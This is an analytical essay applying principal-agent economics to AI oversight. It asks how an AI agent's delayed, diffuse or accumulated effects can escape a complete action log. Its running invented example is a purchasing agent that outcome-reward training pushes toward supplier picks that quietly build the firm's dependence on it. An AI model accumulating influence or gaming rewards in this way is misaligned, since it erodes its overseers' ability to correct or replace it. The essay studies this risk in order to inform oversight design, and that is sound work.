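# Delayed and diffuse consequences of AI agents' actions: can influence stay hidden when every step is logged?

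## Hidden action, verifiability and what a complete log shows

Agency theory is the part of economics that studies what happens when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who wants somewhat different things. Shareholders delegate to managers, car owners to mechanics, and an insurer depends on how carefully its customers drive. In most such relationships the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did. Economists speak of hidden action, or moral hazard, when the agent's conduct affects the principal and the principal cannot observe it or cannot prove it.

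AI agents, software systems built on language models that work through a task in many steps, partly reverse this. A firm that runs one can log every message, search and order. But it may still not know how those steps affected a market, an institution or the people who deal with the agent, because the effects can arrive late, spread thinly over many parties, or build up from steps that each look harmless. This is most worrying when the firm rewards the agent for results and keeps training it on them. The firm could then reward steps that pass every check but improve results through influence that nobody has connected to them.

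### The standard model

Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) set out a model that economists still use. The agent privately chooses an action *a*, in the simplest case a level of effort. The action and a random state of the world together determine a payoff *x*. The principal observes *x* but not *a*, so the agent's pay can depend only on *x*, through a rule *s(x)*. The agent dislikes effort and risk. The principal looks for the rule that leaves her best off, subject to two constraints: the agent must expect to do at least as well as he could elsewhere, and he will take whatever action suits him best under the rule.

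If the principal could observe *a* as well, the constraint about the agent's own choice would drop out. She could write a forcing contract, which penalises any action but the right one, and share the remaining risk in the best possible way. Economists call that outcome first-best. With only *x* to go on, she has to let pay move with the payoff, and the agent ends up bearing luck along with effort. The optimal rule satisfies

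G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

G and U are the principal's and the agent's utility of money, λ and μ are constants, f(x, a) is the probability density of the payoff when the agent takes action *a*, and fₐ is the change in that density as effort rises. The fraction on the right is positive for payoffs that extra effort makes more likely and negative for payoffs that it makes less likely. Because μ is positive, the agent is paid more than under pure risk sharing when the payoff is evidence of effort, and less when it is evidence of slacking.

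In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. With Holmstrom's numbers, an owner who could watch the work would offer flat pay of 1/4 and get an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time, pay has to rise with it, and even the best such contract yields an effort of 1/2.

Holmstrom proved that giving the principal a further signal, such as a supervisor's impression or a report on which part of the machine failed, can make both parties better off if and only if the signal carries information about the action that the payoff does not already contain. This is called the informativeness principle. In the repair example, the owner should pay more for the same running time if the part that failed was outside the repairman's control. Even a very noisy signal can have some value, and a principal also gains from occasional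 random checks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, explains that the principle holds in its simple form only when effort has one dimension. A teacher who earns a bonus on test scores may neglect curiosity and independent thinking, which no test measures well, so a school may do better to ignore the scores when it sets pay.

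The central difficulty in the hidden-action model comes from the agent's aversion to risk. An agent who did not mind risk, and had the money, could pay the principal a fixed fee and keep the whole payoff, and he would then choose the right action with nobody watching. An AI model trained towards the highest expected reward has no obvious aversion to risk, but a firm can't simply set its reward equal to the payoff. In the theory, the payoff is everything the principal cares about, while a firm can train only on the part of the results that it records and turns into reward.

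### Observable, verifiable, and left out of the contract

A fact is verifiable when it can be proved to a third party, so that pay, reward or a penalty can depend on it. CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information*, a textbook unit, counts an action as hidden if the principal cannot observe it or if a court cannot verify it. For example, an employer may know that an employee is coasting but be unable to prove it in court. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the case of a researcher who develops a new technology for a company. Nobody can specify the invention in advance, and its quality and its effect on profit may be impossible to prove afterwards, so there is little on which to base performance pay.

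Contracts therefore stay incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every contingency, or cannot describe it in words that a court could apply. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheap to mine but expensive to burn, and the contract does not mention ash. The mine may be entitled to deliver high-ash coal, and it can charge a high price for switching because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant too much. Economists call this hold-up. The outcome depends on who holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

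In the formal models behind Hart's story, both sides can see exactly what the contract omits. The mine still has bargaining power because the plant depends on it, and that dependence grew openly. But Hart assumes that the plant foresees its exposure and can protect itself by buying the mine or by building at an equal distance from several mines. A principal who does not notice the dependence while it forms will take neither precaution.

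### What the log settles

Economists who apply this theory to AI have mostly assumed that the action is hidden. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervising agent that gives subtasks to other agents. The supervisor does not see everything in their context windows (the limited stretch of text a model works from), cannot tell from their parameters what policy they follow, and may get an explanation composed after the fact instead of their actual reasoning. The paper illustrates the classical remedy with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. A bonus of 100 for finding gold, and nothing otherwise, raises the owner's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433.

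The opposite case, and the most favourable one for oversight, is a firm that logs every input, step and output in a record nobody can tamper with. In Holmstrom's terms, the signal is now the action itself, so on a first reading no hidden action remains. The firm can write a forcing contract, and if it can impose heavy penalties, it need not read much of the log, because a small chance of a check is enough to deter the agent.

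But a forcing contract requires the principal to know which action to force. In Holmstrom's model she does, because she and the agent agree on f(x, a), the probability of each payoff x given an action *a*, even though she can't observe *a* itself. The owner of a complete log can observe *a* but may not know f(x, a). For example, she can prove which supplier the agent chose without knowing what that choice tends to lead to. Holmstrom also considers an agent who learns something about the circumstances before acting, so that the right action depends on what he has learned. A log of inputs would capture much of this knowledge, but not what the agent learned in training about which choices tend to lead to higher payoffs later, because that is stored in its parameters.

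A more mundane difficulty is that somebody has to read the record. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) centres its model on the scarcity of human verification. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially while human time limits the checking, so a gap opens between what agents can execute and what people have time to verify. Using AI to check AI brings false confidence when the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. This constraint is serious, but it comes from limited resources, and more reviewers or better tools would ease it. Even a reviewer with unlimited time would find only the agent's steps in the log, because the log does not record their later effects.

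### Credence goods

For half a century, economists have studied services that customers can observe but whose value they cannot fully judge. Darby and Karni (1973) called these services credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The seller is an expert who both diagnoses the problem and sells the fix. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again but never learns whether it needed a new gearbox.

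*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot. Like a log, the part proves that the mechanic did the work he charged for, so he can no longer bill for a repair he never made. He can still make the wrong repair, and he will if it earns him more. The solution in the paper's model is to set the same profit margin on every repair, so that the mechanic has no reason to prefer one over another. If a cheap repair costs the garage 2 and an expensive one costs 6, prices of 3 and 7 earn it 1 either way, but prices of 3 and 8 give it a reason to sell everyone the expensive one. Competition should push sellers towards equal margins, provided that customers infer each seller's incentives from its prices.

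*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment with 936 participants that varied verifiability and liability separately. Verifiability means the seller must charge for what he provided, and liability means he must provide something good enough to solve the problem. In theory either one is enough to make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability had a crucial effect and verifiability had at best a minor one.

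Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, playing four sellers and four buyers. In theory, verifiability should have doubled total market income from 12 to 24. Over 16 rounds, income was no higher than in a market without any rules. Buyers looked at how low prices were and ignored the margins, and sellers kept cheating unless their instructions gave them some concern for others. Liability solved the problem in single-round markets, but Erlei and Meub did not test it in longer ones. The simulation used one model and 15 markets for each multi-round condition, so it is weak evidence about AI markets in general, though its results are in the same direction as the human data.

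This is discouraging for the owner of a complete log, because the log provides verifiability, which is a weaker instrument than liability. Liability requires someone to establish whether the result was good enough, whereas the rules of the experiments ruled out insufficient treatment. A car owner can check a repair fairly easily by starting the car, but there may be no comparable test for effects on a market or an institution.

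### The purchasing agent

An invented example will serve from here on. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real system.

A firm uses an AI agent to buy supplies. For many orders, several suppliers are equally good in price, quality and delivery, and the agent may pick any of them. Some picks make the firm more reliant on the agent. For example, the supplier may take orders only through a channel that the agent has set up, or the staff who used to know the supplier's people may lose touch with them. The agent receives an outcome reward, a training signal computed from results (here, savings and punctual deliveries) and not from anyone's judgement of the steps. The firm would rather keep its ability to switch to another system or do its own buying, but the reward doesn't measure that ability.

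Each reliance-building pick adds one unit of influence. A unit lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 now, perhaps because the new channel takes time to set up. It adds 0.01 of reward in the following week, as orders go through with fewer queries, and that gain then shrinks by 2% a week. Over the unit's whole life, the gains total 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, five times the initial loss.

This can happen without the agent intending it, as long as the picks raise later reward and the training process can register the gain. The most important case is continual training. Not every form of reliance is bad for the firm, which may welcome the smoother orders. The conflict is over the reliance that the firm would reject if someone put it to a vote.

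### Delay, diffusion and accumulation

The log records every pick, and each one is defensible because the suppliers are equally good. The firm can fail to verify the consequences for any of three reasons.

One is delay, where a consequence appears after someone has already reviewed or rewarded the action. Four weeks after a pick, the gains from that unit add up to about 0.039 against a cost of 0.1, so a monthly review would record a slightly poor choice. The reviewer has made no mistake, because most of the evidence does not exist yet. Extra staff or a finer log would not help her, but more time would, so deferred pay is an obvious thing to try. The Academy's example of a manager who cuts long-term investment to lift this year's earnings has the same structure, except that the delayed consequence is a harm rather than the agent's gain.

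Diffuse consequences pose a different problem. A diffuse consequence may arrive immediately, but it is spread over so many people or causes that each share is lost in ordinary variation. When the agent passes over a supplier, that supplier loses an order the same day, along with all the orders it loses for other reasons. The extra 0.01 of weekly reward is likewise mixed in with the effects of changing prices, demand and delivery times. The difficulty is attribution, which means establishing that a particular action, or a policy of such actions, caused the effect. The firm could wait for years and still be unable to do this for a single order, though it might learn something by comparing a great many orders.

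Accumulated influence leaves a gap in the log even when effects are prompt and traceable. It is the lasting stock of access, reliance, relationships and bargaining position that past actions have built and that affects later results. This stock builds up across orders, so a reviewer can judge each order correctly without ever considering their combined effect. The power plant could have confirmed that every coal delivery met the contract and still depended on the mine just as much. If the purchasing agent adds one unit a week for a year, the stock yields about 0.33 of reward a week by the end, while that week's pick still gives up only 0.1 and still looks like an arbitrary choice between two good suppliers. This calculation assumes that units simply add up. Real reliance may grow more slowly, or may jump when the last employee who knew how to do the buying leaves. Either way, the firm would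 have to measure the stock itself, because an ordinary purchase log doesn't record it.

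## What agency theory says when consequences arrive late

A bank can pay a loan officer the day a loan goes out but may not learn for years whether the borrower will repay. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the United States and Europe pushed banks to pay bonuses later and to claw them back if results turned bad. Jarque and Prescott (2015) recount in *Deferred pay for bank employees* that many people believed banks had separated pay from the long-term consequences of what their employees did.

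The same remedy might help with an AI agent whose actions look fine at review but take effect later. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when deferral helps, but some of their assumptions fit a bank employee much better than a language model.

### One action, many later signals

Lasting effects are hard to model because an agent who works repeatedly can substitute effort in one period for effort in another, and the contract has to deter every such substitution. Hopenhayn and Jarque (2007) avoid this problem in *Moral Hazard and Persistence* by assuming that the agent acts only once, at the start, and that this choice affects output in every later period. The best contract then bases pay on how strongly the whole record of output indicates high effort. When output in each period is independent of the rest, incentives are concentrated in the later periods, because longer records contain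 more information about the agent's effort.

Hopenhayn and Jarque also found that the longer the effect of effort lasts, the less it costs the principal to get high effort. If the effect never ends and the contract allows unlimited punishment, the cost comes arbitrarily close to what the principal would pay if she could see the effort. A lasting consequence helps the principal in this model because each period gives her more evidence about the same action.

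Their principal and agent discount the future equally. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) makes the agent more impatient than the principal, so delaying his pay is costly. At time 0 the agent chooses between action H, which the principal wants, and action L, which costs him Δk less. Verifiable signals such as loan defaults, output or annual reviews then arrive over time. The principal commits at the outset to a rule that sets payments based on the record so far, and payments cannot be negative.

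Suppose she promises a bonus *b* if a particular record has occurred by date *t*. That record has probability p_H after action H and p_L after action L. Choosing H raises the agent's chance of the bonus by p_H − p_L, so b · (p_H − p_L) must be at least Δk. (Here *b* is the bonus's present value to the agent.) The smallest bonus that works has an expected value of

b · p_H = Δk / (1 − p_L / p_H)

The model measures performance by 1 − p_L / p_H, a rescaled likelihood ratio. It is 0 if the record is equally likely after either action, negative if the record is more likely after the wrong action, and close to 1 if the record almost never follows the wrong action. A higher value means a smaller expected payment. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can therefore do no better than to pay only after the record with the highest value at the payment date.

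I(t) denotes this highest ratio, which can rise over time but cannot fall. The record with the highest ratio today could continue in various ways tomorrow. If the agent chose H, the average ratio over those continuations, weighted by their probabilities, equals today's ratio. (A process with this property is called a martingale.) An average cannot exceed every number that goes into it, so at least one continuation has a ratio at least as high as today's. A particular agent's record can still get worse, for example when a loan that looked sound defaults. But the best record an agent could have at a later date is at least as good evidence as the best one at an earlier date, because the principal could always ignore the new signals.

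Waiting thus lets her pay a smaller bonus. Against this, an impatient agent values a distant payment less, so she must promise more to make up for the delay. If Δr is the difference between the two discount rates, her total cost is

Δk · e^(Δr · t) / I(t)

The best pay date maximizes e^(−Δr · t) · I(t). When I(t) changes smoothly, the principal waits until the growth rate of I(t) falls to Δr. This holds if the agent's alternatives are poor. If he has a good outside offer, she must pay him a certain amount anyway, which shortens the deferral and may make it best to pay him partly early and partly late.

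### When early success is a bad sign

In Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's first example, every period ends in success or failure. After the short-sighted action, the chance of success is always 1/2. After the desired action, it is 1 − ρ^t in period *t*, so it starts low and rises. They plot ρ = 2/3, but a slower case, ρ = 0.9, makes the difficulty easier to see.

With ρ = 0.9, the desired action succeeds with probability 10% in period 1, 19% in period 2 and 47% in period 6. It first becomes more likely to succeed than the short-sighted action in period 7, at 52%. So a success in periods 1 to 6 is evidence that the agent took the short-sighted action.

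Anyone who simply counts successes will be misled for even longer. Over the first six periods, the desired action produces 1.8 successes on average and the short-sighted one produces 3. The desired action's running total moves ahead only in period 14. If a firm trained an agent on the number of successes within a credit window, the time after an action during which results still count toward that action's reward, any window shorter than 14 periods would favour the short-sighted action.

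The optimal contract can pay much earlier than that, because the principal knows the probabilities and can reward failure. A single failure in period 1 has a ratio of 0.44, so a bonus that depends on it costs 2.25 times Δk in expectation, before accounting for impatience. Four failures in a row happen 35% of the time after the desired action and 6% of the time after the short-sighted one. Their ratio is 0.82, which lowers the expected cost to 1.22 times Δk. If the agent's discount rate is 5 percentage points per period above the principal's, the optimal contract pays the bonus in period 4 if the agent has failed four times.

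If the difference is only 1 point, the best date moves to period 13, and the contract rewards six failures followed by seven successes. Even an agent who did the right thing would produce that record only about once in 210 attempts, so the bonus would have to be huge. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp therefore also study contracts with a cap on payments. These contracts reward a wider range of records over more dates and require stronger evidence for later payments.

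Most incentive schemes are much cruder than this and pay more for more success. Outcome rewards for AI agents usually work the same way. To turn such a reward into the optimal contract, the firm would have to know in advance that early failure is a good sign, and for how long it remains one.

### Postponing pay without learning anything

Delaying pay helps only if the principal bases the payment on what she has learned in the meantime. Jarque and Prescott cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which loan officers received their incentive pay three months late, with no other change. The officers put less effort into screening borrowers, and the quality of the loans fell. In the formula above, this kind of delay raises the cost of impatience and does not change I(t).

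Even when deferred pay depends on later results, more deferral is not always better. In Jarque and Prescott's two-period model, the principal should sometimes defer a smaller share of pay when the agent's action has a stronger lasting effect, because better information reduces the total incentive she must provide. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) models a bank employee who must both bring in deals and screen them carefully. The bank sees the deals at once but learns about the care only gradually. If the bank would otherwise pay part of the bonus up front regardless of later results, a rule requiring it to wait leads it to tie that money to those results, and care improves. If the bank already tied its bonuses to later results, the same rule can make additional care more expensive to induce, and the bank may settle for less of it.

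### Sannikov's fading stock

An executive or an AI agent acts continually, so the effects of many actions overlap. Sannikov (2012), in *Moral Hazard and Long-Run Incentives*, a draft that he marked as preliminary, models this with a stock that effort builds up and time wears away. Two equations describe it:

dδₜ = (aₜ − κδₜ) dt

dXₜ = (r + κ) δₜ dt + σ dZₜ

In the first equation, aₜ is the agent's effort and δₜ is the stock, which Sannikov calls the firm's fundamentals. Effort adds to the stock, and the stock loses a fraction κ of itself per unit of time. The second equation gives the change in cumulative output, Xₜ. Output depends on the stock plus random noise of size σ, where Zₜ is a continuous random walk. The factor r + κ, where r is the discount rate, scales output so that one unit of effort is worth one unit of output in present value, however fast the stock decays. The principal sees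 output but not the effort or the stock.

Effort today therefore moves all later output, by an amount that shrinks at rate κ. The agent's incentive to work a little harder at time *t* is

Φₜ = E[ (r + κ) ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−(r+κ)(s−t)) Δₛ ds ]

Here Δₛ is how much the agent stands to gain or lose from a change in output at a later time *s*, and E is the expected value. The agent works today because he is exposed to all future results, with nearer results counting most. Even shares he will receive only in two years motivate him now, because today's effort will still affect the firm's performance after he gets them.

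This explains why pay should vest gradually, with the agent's exposure to the firm's results falling roughly as fast as his influence on them. If he could cash in everything after a month, he would have little reason to care about effects that take years to appear. But if he had to hold everything for decades, his pay would depend mostly on events he didn't influence.

The same reasoning applies after dismissal, because the agent's past effort still affects output after he leaves. If his pay stopped the day he left, an agent who expected to lose his job soon would have little reason to put effort into anything with distant results. In Sannikov's optimal contract, the principal dismisses the agent when the value of his deferred pay falls to a certain level above zero, and what he then receives depends on how the firm performs without him.

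Sannikov illustrates this with the example of a chief executive. Every quarter, the firm adds $3 million of its shares to a special account, together with a $2 million loan that he owes. He may sell 10% of the shares each quarter, and the proceeds go first towards the loan. The firm dismisses him if the shares are ever worth less than 80% of what he owes. After dismissal, he keeps selling 10% a quarter, so the remaining shares take about three years on average to sell. Sannikov notes that in practice firms rarely defer pay until after an executive leaves.

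In some models, effects that fade over time do not call for an unusual contract. *Repeated Moral Hazard with Effort Persistence* (Jarque, 2008) also has effects that die away at a constant rate, but assumes that each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome to the agent. The problem then reduces to an ordinary one without lasting effects, and the contract keeps its usual properties.

### The purchasing agent's stock

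The purchasing agent's influence is the same kind of stock, and it decays by 2% a week. A pick that builds reliance loses 0.1 at first and eventually returns 0.5. When the pick is reviewed *n* weeks later, only a fraction 1 − 0.98ⁿ of that return has arrived.

| Length of review | Share of total effect seen | Gain so far | Gain minus initial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 0.010 | −0.090 |
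| 4 weeks | 7.8% | 0.039 | −0.061 |
| 12 weeks | 22% | 0.108 | +0.008 |
| 26 weeks | 41% | 0.204 | +0.104 |
| 52 weeks | 65% | 0.325 | +0.225 |

After a full year, a reviewer would still be missing about a third of the effect. The figures in the table apply only if she can separate one unit's gain from everything else that affects the reward.

In Sannikov's model, tying pay to later output brings the agent's interests closer to the principal's because she wants the stock to grow. The firm in the purchasing example does not want its stock of reliance to grow, but the agent's reward still rises with it. If the firm only extended the credit window from 4 weeks to 12 or more, the reward would begin to favour the picks that build reliance. Later results would help the firm only if it recognised that an unexplained improvement after several months may be a sign of reliance, much as success in period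 3 was a sign of the wrong action.

### What carries over to an AI agent

In Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's model, the principal knows how likely each record of signals is after each action, and she uses the late signals to infer which action the agent took. The owner of a complete log already knows the action but needs the late signals to learn those probabilities. If she also knew the probabilities, she could write a forcing contract without waiting. Deferral can still help her learn which actions to forbid, though a single case will rarely be enough.

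All of these models also assume that informative, verifiable signals eventually arrive. In the purchasing example, savings and delivery times meet this condition, but the firm's ability to switch to another system does not, unless someone finds a way to measure it. If no verifiable signal depends on the agent's choice, p_L equals p_H for every record. The likelihood ratio then stays at 0, and no bonus, whatever its size or date, gives the agent a reason to choose well.

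Even a signal that depends on the choice may take too long to become clear. Sannikov considers a chief executive whose effort adds 5% a year to a firm's value, which fluctuates by 30% a year. After *t* years, the standard error of the estimated effect is 30% / √t, so the effect would take 144 years to reach twice its standard error.

A further difficulty is that these models rely on commitment. The principal binds herself at the start to pay later, and the agent behaves well now because he expects the payment. Training ordinarily changes a model's behaviour only when the firm applies the reward and the parameters change, so a correction planned for six months' time has no effect until then. The purchasing agent would go on making the same picks for 26 weeks while the firm waited for the evidence. Earlier training may already have discouraged similar behaviour, and a model that could predict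 its future training might adjust to it in advance, but a firm would need evidence of either effect before relying on it.

An AI agent is easier to deal with than an employee in two other ways. First, it has no living expenses, and the firm decides how heavily training discounts later rewards. If Δr is 0, the principal loses nothing by waiting for the last informative signal, according to the formula for the best pay date. Second, the firm can make a reward as negative as it likes, whereas these models don't allow payments below zero. The main drawback of waiting is what an uncorrected agent does in the meantime, possibly over thousands of orders. The one-action models omit this drawback because their agent acts only once.

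The last condition is that the agent still cares about pay after he has left. A dismissed executive keeps his unsold shares, so the firm's later results still affect him. Whether a late result affects an AI agent depends on what the firm does with its weights, the learned parameters that determine its behaviour. If the firm keeps updating the same weights, a late result can still change the model, although the model may have changed considerably since the action. If the firm builds the next version from the old weights, the new version may have the same tendencies, and the late result can help to correct them. But if the firm switches to a model that someone else trained from scratch, it has nothing left to reward or penalise. The firm can still usefully consider the late result when it chooses or trains a later system, but that result never gave the old model an incentive.

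Replacing the agent also leaves the stock of influence in place. Suppose the purchasing agent makes one reliance-building pick a week and the firm replaces it after 26 weeks. Less than a quarter of the total effect of those picks will have appeared by then. The suppliers' special channels remain, and the staff still lack the contacts they used to have. If the successor uses the same channels, it starts with about 0.20 of extra reward a week, and that advantage takes about 34 weeks to halve. The firm may conclude that the new model is better at buying, because nothing in the new model's log explains the difference.

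## Why small effects spread over many people cannot be traced to one action

Waiting helps a firm see a delayed effect, but it is much less helpful for seeing a diffuse one. To find a diffuse effect, the firm needs to compare more cases, and it can calculate how many with a standard statistical formula.

### How many cases a small effect requires

Suppose a firm compares *n* cases in which the agent acted one way with *n* cases in which it acted another way. A case might be a customer, an order or a week of trading. Outcomes in each group have a standard deviation of σ, and the difference in action shifts the average outcome by δ. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of σ√(2/n).

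By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When there is no real effect, chance produces such a difference one time in 20. Researchers also want a good chance of noticing an effect that is real, usually 80%, and they call this chance the power of the test. An estimate scatters around the true effect, and 80% of the time it comes out no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true effect must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

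δ = 2.80 · σ · √(2/n)

Solving for *n* gives

n = 2 · 2.80² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

| Effect, in standard deviations | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 |
| 0.001 | about 15.7 million |

The number of cases needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many cases. A single case provides almost no evidence of a small effect. If outcomes follow a bell curve and an action shifts them up by 0.01 standard deviations, the chance of a result above the original average rises from 50% to 50.4%.

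The formula also shows why spreading an effect out helps to hide it. If an action has a fixed total effect T, divided evenly among *n* people, each person's share is T/n. The ratio of that share to the standard error is T / (σ√(2n)), which falls as *n* grows. More cases help only when the effect on each case stays the same, and here it shrinks. If the same total reaches 100 times as many people, the ratio drops to a tenth, even though the firm has complete data on all of them.

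### One pick and a year of picks

The purchasing agent's picks are of this second kind, since every pick that builds reliance has the same small effect. Suppose a vendor runs the agent at many firms, and each firm's weekly reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. One such pick adds 0.01 to the following week's reward. To detect that effect, the vendor would have to compare about 157,000 firms where the agent made such a pick with 157,000 where it did not. A single firm would need about 6,000 years of weekly data to make the same comparison.

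The effect of a whole year of picks is far easier to detect. By then the stock adds 0.33 to the weekly reward and the current pick subtracts 0.1, so the agent earns about 0.23 more than one that never builds reliance. The vendor could detect this difference in a single week with about 310 firms in each group. It would then know that the policy raises the reward, but would need other evidence to tell whether the gain came from reliance or better buying. None of the 52 picks would stand out, because no pick contributes more than 0.01 to that week's reward.

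### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Advertising offers a real test of these numbers, because online sellers can record who saw an advertisement and what each person later bought. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with large US retailers and financial firms, whose campaigns cost $2.8 million in total. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a group that could see the advertisements or to a control group, with hundreds of thousands of people in each. The median campaign lasted 14 days. The retailers' data covered purchases in shops as well as online.

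The standard deviation of people's spending was about ten times the mean. In the typical retail campaign, a person spent $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75, and the advertisements cost $0.14 per person. To earn a 25% return at a gross margin of 50%, the campaign had to add $0.35 to each person's spending. That is 0.0047 standard deviations, so by the formula, the experiment needs about 720,000 people in each group. With 100,000 people in each group, it would fail to detect this return about three times in four.

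The median standard error of the return on investment was 26.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of returns consistent with the data, was about 100 points wide. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports a median width of over 100 points. A campaign that seemed to break even might therefore have lost half its money or earned a 50% profit.

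Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one with no effect on sales. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times as large, and the median financial experiment 1,241 times as large.

Lewis and Rao caution that these results may not apply to small firms or new products. They also found that similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising, which fits their argument that firms get too little feedback to learn which amount is right.

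Even a perfect experiment would not show which sales an advertisement caused. In another of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement costs half a cent per viewer and each extra sale earns $30, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Suppose 6,000 people see it, and 60 of them would have bought the product anyway. The experiment could show that the advertisement raised sales from 60 to 61, but the 61 purchase records would not identify the extra sale.

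### The value of a better chief executive

An effect worth a large sum of money can be just as hard to detect. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) estimated that a firm run by the 250th most talented chief executive would gain only 0.016% in value if the most talented one took over. Sannikov quotes this figure as 0.16%, or $16 million for a $10 billion firm, and calls it "virtually undetectable" against movements in the share price. The original figure is a tenth of that, or $1.6 million.

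If the firm's value fluctuates by 30% a year, as in Sannikov's example, it moves by about $190 million on an ordinary day. By the formula, detecting the difference between the two executives would take about 55 million firm-years in each group, or about 550,000 with Sannikov's larger number. Gabaix and Landier inferred the effect from executive pay and firm size rather than measuring it in share prices. They used a model in which firms compete for talent, so their estimate depends on that model being right.

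### When more data do not help

The sample-size formula assumes that the two groups differ only in the agent's action and that each case varies independently of the others. If either assumption fails, the firm may miss an effect no matter how many cases it collects.

Many firms will have no proper comparison group. A firm that uses one agent with one policy for all its orders can only compare results from before and after it adopted the agent, and prices, demand and staff will have changed in the meantime. Even if the agent varies its picks, they may depend on the type of order. For example, it may send routine orders, which would have gone smoothly anyway, through its own channel. The resulting bias does not shrink as the number of orders grows.

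Small effects are especially vulnerable to this kind of bias. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, the advertisements explain only 0.0000054 of the variance in individual spending. If analysts overlook a factor that explains 0.0001 of it, that factor explains 18 times as much as the advertisements do. Lewis and Rao cite an industry executive who compared people who had seen an advertisement with people who had not, and reported a 300% improvement. If that were right, advertising should cost at least ten times as much as it does. Random assignment removes this bias, so randomised comparisons are an obvious safeguard where a firm can run them.

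Shared shocks can hide small effects even with random assignment. Suppose 1% of the variance in order results comes from conditions common to every order in the same market, and the firm uses one policy in market A and another in market B. As the number of orders grows, the other 99% averages out, but the shared part does not. The standard error levels off at σ√(2 · 0.01), or 0.14 standard deviations, so the firm can't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, it would need at least 1,570 markets in each group, however many orders it had in each market.

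If both policies are used in the same market, a shared shock affects both groups equally and cancels out of the comparison. But the effects of one policy may then spill over to the other group. If the agent's buying pushes up a price, orders in the comparison group cost more too, and the difference between the groups will be zero at any sample size, even though the agent raised the price. If the agent moves an order from one supplier to another, comparing the two suppliers overstates the effect, because the same order is counted as a loss for one and a gain for the other.

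The firm could prevent most spillovers by comparing entire markets, but that brings back the shared shocks and leaves far fewer cases to compare. For effects on institutions, there may be only one case. A country has only one court system, so an agent that changed how the courts worked would leave no unaffected part of the country for comparison.

### Many causes of one result

The difficulty so far has been noise, but *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that people who work together face a related problem even if they can measure their joint output exactly. Border's lecture notes of the same title (2004) give a full proof.

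The members of a team choose how hard to work, and each bears the cost of his own effort. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, only the team's total output *x*. The team divides all of this output among its members, with member *i* receiving sᵢ(x). Effort is efficient when one more unit of it adds as much to output as it costs the member who makes it. But member *i* receives only the fraction sᵢ′(x) of any extra output, so he will choose the efficient level only if that fraction is 1. The members' fractions must add up to 1, so they cannot all be 1 in a team of two or more.

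This argument covers only smooth sharing rules, but Border also proves the result for rules that jump. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount ε. Any member who let this happen would save about ε in effort. Since nobody knows who slacked, the rule must cut each member's pay by about ε to deter them all, so total pay must fall by about n · ε. But a team that distributes exactly what it produces has only ε less to distribute. With ten members and a shortfall of $1, total pay would have to fall by about $10.

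An outside party can solve this problem by keeping what the team forfeits. Each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus must be larger than the member's cost of effort, and the bonuses must total less than the output. Every member then has a reason to do his part, because he loses the whole bonus if he slacks. Holmstrom sees this as a role for the principal, who can run a scheme in which pay does not add up to output. The scheme works without identifying who did what, but someone has to know the efficient output in advance.

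Later work found ways for a team to do without an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, studied teams whose members dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, can produce efficient effort in more cases than any other contract that pays out exactly what the team produces.

*Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper, considers teams whose output can be measured along several dimensions. Outside special cases, a team can reach efficiency without fining anyone or wasting output if and only if the number of dimensions exceeds Σaᵢ / (n − 1), where n is the number of members and aᵢ is the number of separate choices member *i* makes. For three members with one choice each, the threshold is 1.5, so two measures are enough. Ten members with 20 choices each would need 23 measures. AI agents make a great many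 choices, so a firm using them would need correspondingly many outcome measures.

### Finding the responsible step in a log

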